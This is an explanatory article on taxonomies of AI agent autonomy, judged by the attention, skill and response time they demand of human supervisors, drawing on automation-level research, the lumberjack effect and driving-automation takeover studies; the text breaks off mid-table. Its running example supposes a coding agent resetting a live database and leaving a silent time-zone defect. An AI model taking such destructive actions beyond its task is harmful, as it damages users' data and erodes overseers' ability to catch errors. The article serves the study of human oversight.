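# Judging AI Agent Autonomy Taxonomies by the Demands They Place on Human Supervisors

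## What is a taxonomy of agent autonomy, and what does supervising an agent involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A coding agent asked to fix a bug will typically search the code, edit it, run the tests, read the results and try again. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) does not count tools that only auto-complete code as agents, because they do not plan and act by themselves. Agents make mistakes, some of which delete data or expose secrets before anyone has looked at the result.

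The supervisor is the person responsible for noticing and correcting an agent's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as monitoring combined with intervention, and stresses that the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do it. It also recommends that organisations assign the role explicitly and train people for it. With agents, the role usually falls to whoever typed the request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that agents which ask for approval as they work blur the line between user and overseer.

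An autonomy taxonomy sorts systems or actions into named categories, usually numbered levels, by how independently they operate. Organisations use the levels to decide how much human supervision a system needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that an outside body issue certificates of autonomy, which could inform risk assessments.

### Three things a level may describe

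A level of autonomy can refer to what a system is able to do, what it is allowed to do without asking, or what a person has to do while it works. People often confuse these meanings.

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability, or how well it performs tasks, from its autonomy, which is the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. An agent with excellent test scores has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching.

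Users also set permissions, and they differ a good deal in what they allow. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how much independence they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. The answers are self-reported and most of the variation remained unexplained, but the results suggest that the type of task is a poor guide to how much freedom an agent has in practice.

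The supervisor's job is harder to define. Feng and colleagues propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Mitchell and colleagues object that such schemes leave out the mental work each role requires. An approver who does the job properly has to judge every decision as an expert in the task, foresee side effects, keep track of the plan and remember what the agent has already done, but the term also covers someone who clicks "yes" without reading.

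Supervisory demand is the attention, skill and response time a person needs to catch and correct a system's errors.

### How researchers measure the three demands

Attention is the time and thought a person spends watching the agent. Researchers most commonly measure it by asking people to rate their workload. The Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s, collects ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, and combines them into a weighted average. An overall workload score needs careful interpretation when people use agents, because it combines the work an agent saves with the watching it adds. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, which used its own questions, 83% of developers agreed that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents both agreed with that and rated at least five of ten supervision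 activities as very or extremely demanding.

A person can feel busy and still not know what is going on, so researchers also test situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. In the best-known test, the experimenter freezes the task at unpredictable moments, asks questions about all three, and compares the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. For a coding agent, the experimenter might ask which files it has changed, why the last test failed and what it will try next. In an alternative method, the experimenter asks the questions one at a time while the task continues, and times the answers.

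*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) synthesizes 14 systematic reviews of such tools. The freeze method detected the expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for the real-time method. People's ratings of their own awareness mostly didn't correlate with either measure, and seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. A supervisor's assurance that they were following along is therefore weak evidence that they were. Eye tracking avoids self-report but measures only perception, so it can show that someone looked at the line but not whether they understood it.

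Skill is what the supervisor must know in order to recognise an error and put it right. The direct measure is to plant known errors, give the same work to people with different qualifications, and compare their catch rates, the catch rate being the share of wrong or harmful actions that a supervisor stops. A catch rate by itself can mislead, since a person who rejects everything will score 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for this problem, takes in the false alarms too. If H is the share of wrong actions the supervisor stops and F the share of sound actions they stop, then sensitivity is

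d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Take one supervisor who stops 84% of wrong actions and 16% of sound ones, and another who stops 50% and 2.3%. Both have a d′ of about 2. They are equally good at telling right from wrong, but the second is more reluctant to object and lets half the errors through. More training in the subject might do little for that second supervisor.

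Response time is the time from the start of an error to its correction, during which the supervisor has to notice the error, understand it and act. The time margin is the time left before the error becomes irreversible, minus the time the supervisor needs for those three steps. If the margin is negative, even the best supervisor will correct the error too late. Bainbridge (1983) concluded in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, that a manual shutdown is enough if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, but that the response must be automatic if a failure unfolds within seconds. She added that nobody should build the plant if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

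### Why watching a machine is hard

The oldest finding here is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they monitor. Norman Mackworth described it in 1948 and found a robust decline after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the decades of work since. Reactions also slow down. Rest breaks, interruptions and feedback on performance reduce the effect, but Mackworth found that urging people to pay attention did nothing. The cause is still disputed. Watchers may become less able to tell signals from background (a fall in d′), more reluctant to report what they see, or inattentive for stretches. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks with brief, simple signals, such as a clock hand that jumps two steps. An agent's log is wordier and more varied, so the half-hour figure is at best a rough guide to how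 long someone can read one attentively.

Complacency is reduced checking of a system because it has usually been right. It depends on the system's record and on what else the person has to do, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on time spent watching. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. This is a problem for supervising agents, since people use them largely to get on with something else.

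Situation awareness also suffers, because people build it by doing the work. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly lacks this understanding and must act on minimal information.

Bainbridge's larger argument, which later writers on automation keep returning to, is that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hard part. The operator must step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine work. But skills fade without use, and the machine now does the routine work that used to maintain them. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful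 automatic systems, which rarely need help, may therefore require the greatest investment in training people.

A second irony is that when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, the person supervising it cannot verify in real time that each decision is correct. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues apply all this to agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their evidence for skill loss comes largely from research on other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, so it is better treated as a well-founded concern than as a measured effect. Supervisors can usually stop a coding agent with little disruption, unlike a power station, but they may find it hard to undo what the agent has already done.

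### One agent, three ways of supervising it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add delivery dates to an online shop's order system. The agent makes two mistakes. It resets the live database instead of a test copy. It also stores the dates without a time zone, so some customers will see the wrong day. The second mistake is a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and passes the available checks.

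The developer could supervise this agent in at least three ways. The entries below are reasoned from the set-up and are not measurements.

| Arrangement | Attention | Skill | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each command | Many short interruptions | Foreseeing what a command will do | Little pressure, because the agent waits |
| Review the finished change | None during the run, then a solid block | Understanding and judging unfamiliar code | No pressure over the code; too late for harm during the run |
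| Watch the log, with an off-switch | Unbroken | Recognising trouble from partial signs | Seconds |

Approving commands means answering permission prompts, in which an agent asks a person to allow one specific action before carrying it out. The developer can study the reset command for ten minutes and still save the database, but they need to notice that it names the live system. That is a different skill from spotting a missing time zone, and care in one kind of check does not seem to carry over to the other. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and 61% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Approvals can also become habitual, so people look less closely at prompts that need just as much attention.

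A developer who reviews only the finished change can do other things while the agent works. But the review comes too late to save the database, and the code under review may contain no trace of the command that emptied it. The developer can still look for the time-zone error without time pressure, but finding it takes real competence. In the survey, 51% of developers said that problems in plausible-looking code were difficult to spot. One of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent quite a bit of time working out how to change a font size, because the agent had written the code. Others described having to review everything again after each repair, in case the agent had altered something else.

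Watching the log most resembles Bainbridge's control room. The reset may finish before the developer has read the log line that reports it. The developer needs expertise to know when to press the switch, though not to press it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their interviewees rarely watched agents live, and then only glanced, noticing trouble through indirect cues such as an unusually long run. In the later and larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. These results need not conflict, because the interviewees mostly handed over small tasks that finished quickly, and survey respondents may have counted an occasional look as watching.

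The usual phrase "human in the loop" is too coarse to separate these cases. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines a person as in the loop if the process can produce nothing without them, and on the loop if they can correct it from outside, either as it runs or in periodic reviews. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that each position involves different information, delay and workload, and that a user who approves only a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command.

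The agent has the same capability in all three arrangements. In the last two it also has the same permissions, since it may run to the end without asking anyone, but one leaves the developer free until the work is done while the other requires constant attention. A level based only on capability, or only on permission, would be the same for both. An organisation that sets supervision by level is relying on the level to reflect more than capability or permission. The test of any autonomy taxonomy is whether someone who knows an agent's level also knows how much attention, skill and response time its supervisor will need.

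## Did earlier scales of automation predict how well people supervise?

Engineers were numbering levels of automation long before AI agents existed, and psychologists have had decades to test whether those levels predict how well the person in charge performs. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviews how operators control the arms and sensors of a remote undersea vehicle when a computer does more or less of the work. Thomas Sheridan later wrote in the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the two wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

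The wording below stays close to that of a presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole task |
| 2 | The computer offers options |
| 3 | The computer offers options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action and the person chooses whether to perform it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves |
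| 6 | The computer selects an action and performs it unless the person stops it within a given time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer acts on its own and ignores the person |

Level 5 is the permission prompt, where the system waits for the person's approval before acting. At level 6, the system acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, so a supervisor who looks away lets errors through instead of only holding up the work.

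The veto is useful only if the person has enough time to judge the action, and the scale does not specify how long they get. Ten seconds may be enough to recognise a command that names the live database, but nobody can judge a 400-line code change in that time, yet both cases are at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mainly in what the system tells the person afterwards. How much that matters depends on whether the person can still undo the action, which the scale does not record.

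Sheridan notes that critics complained the scale gave no guidance on how to use it in designing systems. He replies that he and Verplank never intended it to. An organisation that decides how to supervise a system from its level on such a scale therefore expects more of the scale than its inventors did.

### Rating each part of the work separately

A single number also cannot describe a system that does most of the analysis and decision-making but carries out no actions. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating automation from manual to fully automatic at each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

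In a hospital, for example, one device may alert staff to abnormal symptoms, another may combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, a third may recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump may deliver it. The stages are largely independent, so a doctor can receive a fully automated diagnosis and still choose the treatment unaided.

The four-stage model separates agents that the ten levels group together. A coding agent that asks before each command is at level 5, and so is a backup tool that asks before deleting copies more than a year old. The owner of the backups can check the tool's one rule at a glance. But the coding agent has searched the files, diagnosed the fault and chosen a fix before it asks, and a developer has to reconstruct all of that to judge the command properly.

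Researchers combine stages and levels into the degree of automation. A system has a higher degree if it automates a stage more fully, or if it automates later stages as well as earlier ones. Write the levels of system A at the four stages as (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) and those of system B as (b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄). When the later stages build on the earlier ones, as they usually do, B has the higher degree if

bᵢ ≥ aᵢ at every stage i, and bᵢ > aᵢ at one stage or more.

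This rule ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. Suppose one agent analyses a whole codebase thoroughly and stops there, while another analyses very little but edits files by itself. The first is more automated at an early stage and the second at a late one. A numbered scale has to rank one above the other, even though nobody has a unit for comparing automation at different stages.

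### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments to test whether the degree of automation predicts human performance. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control or aviation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result. They then calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which measures agreement between two rankings. Tau is +1 if the more automated condition always ranks higher by result, −1 if it always ranks lower, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

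| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average τ | How the experiments split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 4 not |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no effect, 2 better |

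More automation went with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when people had to take over. Wickens named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with software that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. A surgeon using the more automated version should be faster and more accurate while it works but do worse than other surgeons if it fails.

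The four results vary in strength. The gain in routine performance is clear. The drop in workload fell short of the team's threshold for statistical significance, and the loss of awareness only just passed the usual threshold. The method was also coarse because the team treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. A zero may therefore mean that automation made no difference or that the experiment was too small to show one.

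The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also selects the action. The average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps a person's understanding fresh, and that people lose this when the system chooses for them. However, they looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and at least two of the six experiments didn't measure performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from at most four experiments. If the finding holds, the steepest change would come before the first level of most agent taxonomies, because nearly everything called an agent selects its own actions. The levels in those taxonomies would then separate systems that all share the problem.

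Onnasch and colleagues also found no optimum at a medium level of automation, although that level is often recommended for combining the benefits of low and high automation. Each step up seemed to improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation failed.

### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Most of the participants in these experiments were students. This became a central concern after 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to models of how people work with automation. The special issue came amid worry that research methods were lagging behind the push towards automated cars, trucks and drones, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

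David Kaber, who had developed a scale with Mica Endsley in 1999, opened the issue. He pointed out that individual experiments gave inconsistent results, and argued that levels are of little use to designers if nobody can connect them to what operators do. He still wanted to keep the levels. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) explains his remedy, a more detailed scale that would describe performance, workload and situation awareness at each level, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. He worked through the driving levels as an example.

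Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning thought this would refine a faulty idea. They had come to doubt the scales through their own research on nuclear control rooms, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list simulator studies going back to 1997. Their reply to Kaber has a blunt subtitle about throwing the baby out with the bathwater. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, observe that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and they set out the results of those four:

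- Air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation on any of the six outcomes.
- Airline pilots in a full simulator did better with more automation. The experiment had no measure of what happened when they took over by hand.
- Military personnel trying out a futuristic task showed no effect on performance or awareness.
- Military personnel working outside their own expertise did worse with more automation even while it was working.

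This is a poor basis for predicting how professionals will perform. It is also a poor basis for concluding that they are immune, because only the experiment with air traffic controllers tested how professionals coped after a breakdown.

Jamieson and Skraaning add two cases in which practitioners tried levels of automation and gave them up. Several airlines wrote policies with rigid levels of flight-deck automation and later dropped them, according to a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that have no single order from less to more automated. Agents pose a similar problem, since a user may let one edit files freely but not use the network. The second case is weaker evidence. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had been reviewing the scales for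 five or six meetings asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. The designers there wanted help with building equipment, so their silence is little evidence about whether the scales predict how well people supervise it.

The other replies were more sympathetic to the scales, though none defended them as complete. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified parts of it and elaborated others. In Kaber's summary, Wickens also wanted the model to account for sudden changes in how people respond between one level and the next. Sheridan, at least in his textbook, defended the scale only as a way of describing systems. Mary Cummings made nearly the same point as a criticism, saying that levels were useful for classification but not for design.

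Endsley kept the levels of automation but made them one variable among several. Her Human-Autonomy System Oversight model covers the person, the task, the system and the environment, and its other variables include the interface and the wider way in which person and machine interact. Under this model, two agents at the same level can place quite different demands on a supervisor, for instance because one shows what it is doing and the other shows only a loading icon. The model is probably more accurate than a scale of levels, but it is harder to use because an organisation has to find out about all those factors before it can predict anything.

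Jamieson and Skraaning then published their own test, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant used a computerised system for working through procedures, in a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. The crews' awareness increased with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect would have reduced it. They found no effect of automation on workload or on how well the crews handled a failure.

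Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their strongest objection is that the simulated fault was a plant valve stuck open, while the computerised procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect is about people who lose their automated help or receive bad help from it. A crew with a good assistant might well handle a broken valve better without contradicting the effect.

They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators which readings were important at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning later answered that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for this kind of plant, so the same complaint would apply to any alternative. That is a fair point about the field, but the measure still didn't test whether operators knew the current state of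 the plant.

The number of crews was also small. Eight in each condition was enough to reveal a large rise in awareness but perhaps not a moderate drop in performance. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for no difference against the evidence for one, would be more informative than a non-significant result. The crews' own ratings of how far they had dropped out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance showed no similar pattern. They had some reason to discount them, since Moens and colleagues found that self-ratings of awareness are weak evidence.

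Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings, and they call it an open question whether the effect carries over to those settings.

The disagreement is partly about research methods, and it is older than the meta-analysis. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reported on a workshop where nine experts concluded that "experienced subjects are essential for research". The same experts wanted studies at every level of realism, because a laboratory task can miss conditions that matter and researchers cannot cause failures at will in a real plant. Students may still be useful stand-ins for some purposes. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ran three large experiments on how to use novices to study common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope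 simulator.

People who supervise AI agents do not closely resemble either the students or the nuclear crews. The student experiments may exaggerate a developer's difficulties with the subject matter, because a developer usually knows far more about code than a student knows about a simulated power plant after a few hours of practice. Nuclear crews hold licences, follow written procedures and work as a team, while a developer typically works alone and has had no training in supervision, so the nuclear experiment may understate how hard it is to supervise without colleagues or procedures. None of these experiments establishes how large the lumberjack effect would be for an agent's supervisor.

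### What counts as a failure of automation

The argument over the valve led to a further exchange about what researchers should mean by "automation failure". In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that defining the term too narrowly or too broadly weakens any model of how people respond. They argue that a model that counts only broken components leaves out many real accidents, while one that counts every bad outcome predicts nothing in particular. They propose a classification that distinguishes isolated faults, failures in the interaction between automatic systems, and breakdowns between the automation and its user.

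van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, sort failures by mechanism instead. A part may break. The automation may work as designed in a situation that its designers did not foresee. It may coordinate badly with the person, for example by acting on information that the person cannot see. Or several automatic functions may interfere with one another.

Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had software that pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds if a sensor indicated a steep angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were in. It repeated this for as long as those conditions lasted. In two fatal crashes, the sensor was wrong and the software worked as designed. The designers had expected pilots to respond with a standard checklist, but the faulty sensor also set off many other alarms, which the pilots were already diagnosing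 when the nose went down.

Endsley objected that Skraaning and Jamieson's classification does not set out causes and effects and underplays the barriers that can stop a failure from becoming an accident. She also repeated the criticisms of the nuclear experiment. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had wanted to help researchers design more realistic experiments, not to build a causal model. Neither side persuaded the other, but many participants in the exchange agreed that laboratory failures are too uniform, and no one defended current practice.

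This matters more for AI agents than the argument about students. In the meta-analysis, performance after a failure meant performance after a complete breakdown, when people knew the automation had stopped and did the task by hand. The equivalent for a coding agent is a crash halfway through a job, which leaves the developer to finish it. Such crashes do happen, but other mistakes do more damage. The agent that resets a live database is still running after it has carried out a valid command in the wrong place, and it will go on to the next step. A silent defect gives even less sign that anyone needs to take over.

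The meta-analysis contains some evidence on such mistakes. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice, or missing a problem that the automation had failed to flag, as a loss of situation awareness. They pooled these errors with people's answers to questions about what was going on, so the average doesn't show how often people caught the automation's mistakes, which is what a supervisor of agents most needs to know. That average was also one of the less secure results.

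### What a level can and cannot tell a supervisor

In older research, scales of automation partly predicted how well people supervise. People in laboratory tasks tended to do worse at taking over from more automated systems, probably more so when the system also chose the actions. It would be unwise to assume that AI agents are an exception.

But a tendency across experiments does not reliably predict how one person will perform. If there were no ties in the rankings, an average τ of −0.34 would mean that the more automated condition came out worse in about 67 of every 100 comparisons and better in the other 33. Ranks also leave out the size of the difference, so they cannot show whether a supervisor needs five more seconds or five more minutes to understand a fault, which matters greatly when an agent is emptying a database.

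Two developers might supervise the same agent with the same permissions, even though one wrote the order system the agent is changing and the other joined the company last week. Any of these scales would put both at the same level, because the scales describe how the work is divided and leave out who does the human part. The newcomer will take longer to notice a fault and may miss it entirely. An organisation could sensibly use a level as a warning that people may struggle to take over from a more automated agent, but it would still have to find out how long its own supervisors take to notice faults and how many they miss.

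## Do the driving automation levels match what the driver must do?

The best-known autonomy taxonomy is for cars, and several scales for AI agents are modeled on it. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a reasonably skilled person could. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, it gives the person a named role at every level, so it ought to show more clearly what a supervisor has to do.

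SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the levels as standard J3016. For the first edition, in January 2014, it largely adopted the levels of BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, and added a sixth for full automation. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and ISO, the international standards body, publishes an equivalent version. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the most important change in that edition was a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a successor under the same title, begun in August 2023.

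### How the levels divide the driving

The standard starts from the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination or route.

The fallback is the separate job of carrying on driving or bringing the car to a safe stop when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, such as dry motorways in daylight. The level depends on whether a person or the system does each of these jobs.

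| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Person's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 Driver assistance | One each | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2 Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3 Conditional | System | System | Person | Fallback-ready user |
| 4 High | System | System | System | Passenger |
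| 5 Full | System | System | System | Passenger |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system works. A Level 4 system is limited to certain areas, such as one city centre, while a Level 5 system has no such limits. The levels apply to features, not whole cars. The same car might have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking, so its owner could be both a driver and a passenger on the same trip.

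### Demand does not fall steadily

At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must still watch the road, notice the system's mistakes and correct them at once. The system may give no warning, because it can recognise only some of the hazards a driver must handle. The driver has less to do than at Level 1 but must watch the road just as closely. The driver's task resembles the monitoring work in which psychologists find the vigilance decrement and complacency. Staying attentive may well be harder at Level 2 than in ordinary driving, because steering keeps a driver occupied.

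At Level 3, the person becomes a fallback-ready user, who need not supervise the system but must be qualified and able to drive, and ready to take over when the system issues a request. SAE International calls this readiness "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring. For example, someone can be receptive to a telephone's ring without monitoring the telephone. The fallback-ready user must also respond to obvious faults that trigger no request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror.

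A fallback-ready user needs to pay much less attention than a Level 2 driver, but may find taking over harder. A Level 2 driver who has been watching the road already knows about the lorry in the next lane, while a fallback-ready user may have been reading and has to notice the lorry and decide what to do in the time the system allows. The standard mentions "at least several seconds" and says the request to take over must come early enough for an appropriate response, but it doesn't give an exact number.

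At Level 4, the passenger can sleep while the feature is running. A single number can't represent both the attention and the skill required, because they change differently across the levels. The attention required stays high from Level 0 to Level 2, drops sharply at Level 3 and reaches zero at Level 4. The skill required barely changes up to Level 3, since the person must be able to drive at any of those levels, and then falls to zero at Level 4.

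Even these descriptions hold only for cars on sale that people use as intended. A carmaker assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. A fallback-ready user who has fallen asleep still counts as one. A prototype designed for Level 4 is also at Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to intervene. The same level can therefore apply to a car whose passenger is asleep in the back and to one whose test driver has one of the most demanding monitoring jobs on the road.

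### How long people take to take over

Level 3 depends on people taking over in time, and researchers have tested this extensively. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined data from 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. In a typical experiment, participants sat in a driving simulator, often with something else to do, while the car drove itself until a warning sounded or a hazard appeared. The takeover time ran from that moment until they braked, steered or pressed a button.

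The average of the 520 mean times was 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h a car covers about 90 metres in that time. But the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular situation. The longest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry.

Urgency had one of the largest effects on takeover time. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations, such as a collision less than eight seconds away, 3.03 seconds in moderately urgent ones and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. People with more time used it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time is therefore partly a choice, so a mean of four seconds does not show that people needed that long.

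Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

| Comparison | Average difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone, instead of having free hands | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
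| Request to take over, instead of none | −0.58 s |

A secondary task slowed people much more if they had something in their hands. That suggests much of the delay is physical, since the person has to put the object down and reach for the wheel. Tasks that were only mentally demanding had no clear effect on how long people took.

Mental distraction may still be harmful. These experiments measure the time until the person first does something to the controls, often turning the wheel by two degrees, and the person may not yet understand what is happening. Some experiments found that people under high mental workload or with little time responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or swerving too hard, so a short takeover time can be a sign of panic.

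Takeover times averaged 2.14 seconds in the Level 2 experiments and 2.80 seconds in those at Level 3 and above. In a statistical model that held urgency, the secondary task and the type of warning constant, takeovers at the higher levels were about half a second slower. That gap seems small compared with the difference between having to watch the road and being free to read.

These figures may be optimistic for ordinary drivers. Most of the experiments tested the same people in more than one condition, and practice alone shortened responses by about a second, whereas the owner of a reliable Level 3 car might go months without a takeover request. But only five of the 129 experiments took place in real cars, and people in a simulator may respond more slowly because they know they can't get hurt. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang,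 Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road. If so, their speed is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would respond.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

If a carmaker gives drivers seven seconds to take over, the danger comes from the few who need eight, not those who respond in two or three. The mean can obscure these slower drivers because takeover times are skewed. They can't fall below zero, but some are far longer than average.

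Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3.3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds, roughly what one experiment in the review found for young drivers in medium traffic. If the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 4 in 1,000 drivers would fail to take over within seven seconds. If they followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about 20 in 1,000 would fail, five times as many with the same mean and standard deviation.

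The published means also leave out the worst cases. A participant who never responded had no takeover time to record, so they usually didn't count towards the mean. Zhang and colleagues point this out and warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to decide how many seconds are safe. They found that conditions with longer means also had more variable times (the correlation was 0.82), so the mean gives some indication of the slowest responses, but not of how often a driver is asleep.

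Researchers who study this problem use a quantity very close to the time margin. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, an experiment from 2025, the "comfort buffer" is the time budget minus the time the driver needs to complete the evasive action:

comfort buffer = time budget − time to control.

A negative time margin means the driver has not finished avoiding the obstacle by the time the car would have reached it. The experiment always gave drivers seven seconds, across three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task. How well seven seconds worked depended heavily on the situation.

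Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse again if it becomes much too long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm because they can see nothing wrong. The review proposes that the car should predict how long each driver will need in the particular situation and add a buffer. That is sensible if the prediction is good, but the drivers who most need extra time are presumably also the hardest to predict.

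### What if the driver does not respond?

Under the definition of Level 3, the system disengages "an appropriate time" after issuing a request for the driver to take over. In a 2018 paper, Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on human–machine systems, and Thomas Sheridan, co-inventor of the ten-level scale, asked what happens in the extreme case, when the driver has not taken over by then. Inagaki's 2018 lecture *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what? Automated driving for whom?") sets out the argument.

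The system controls when the handover happens, but it cannot make the driver take over. With ten seconds' notice at 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres while the driver tries to understand a situation they have not been following. Inagaki compares this with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected at high altitude after the airspeed readings disagreed, and the professional pilots then handled the aircraft wrongly.

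Inagaki and Sheridan compared four ways for a car to hand over control. Three of them borrow from the older ten-level scale, including an extra level, 6.5, at which a system acts and informs the person at the same time.

| Design | Message to the driver | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
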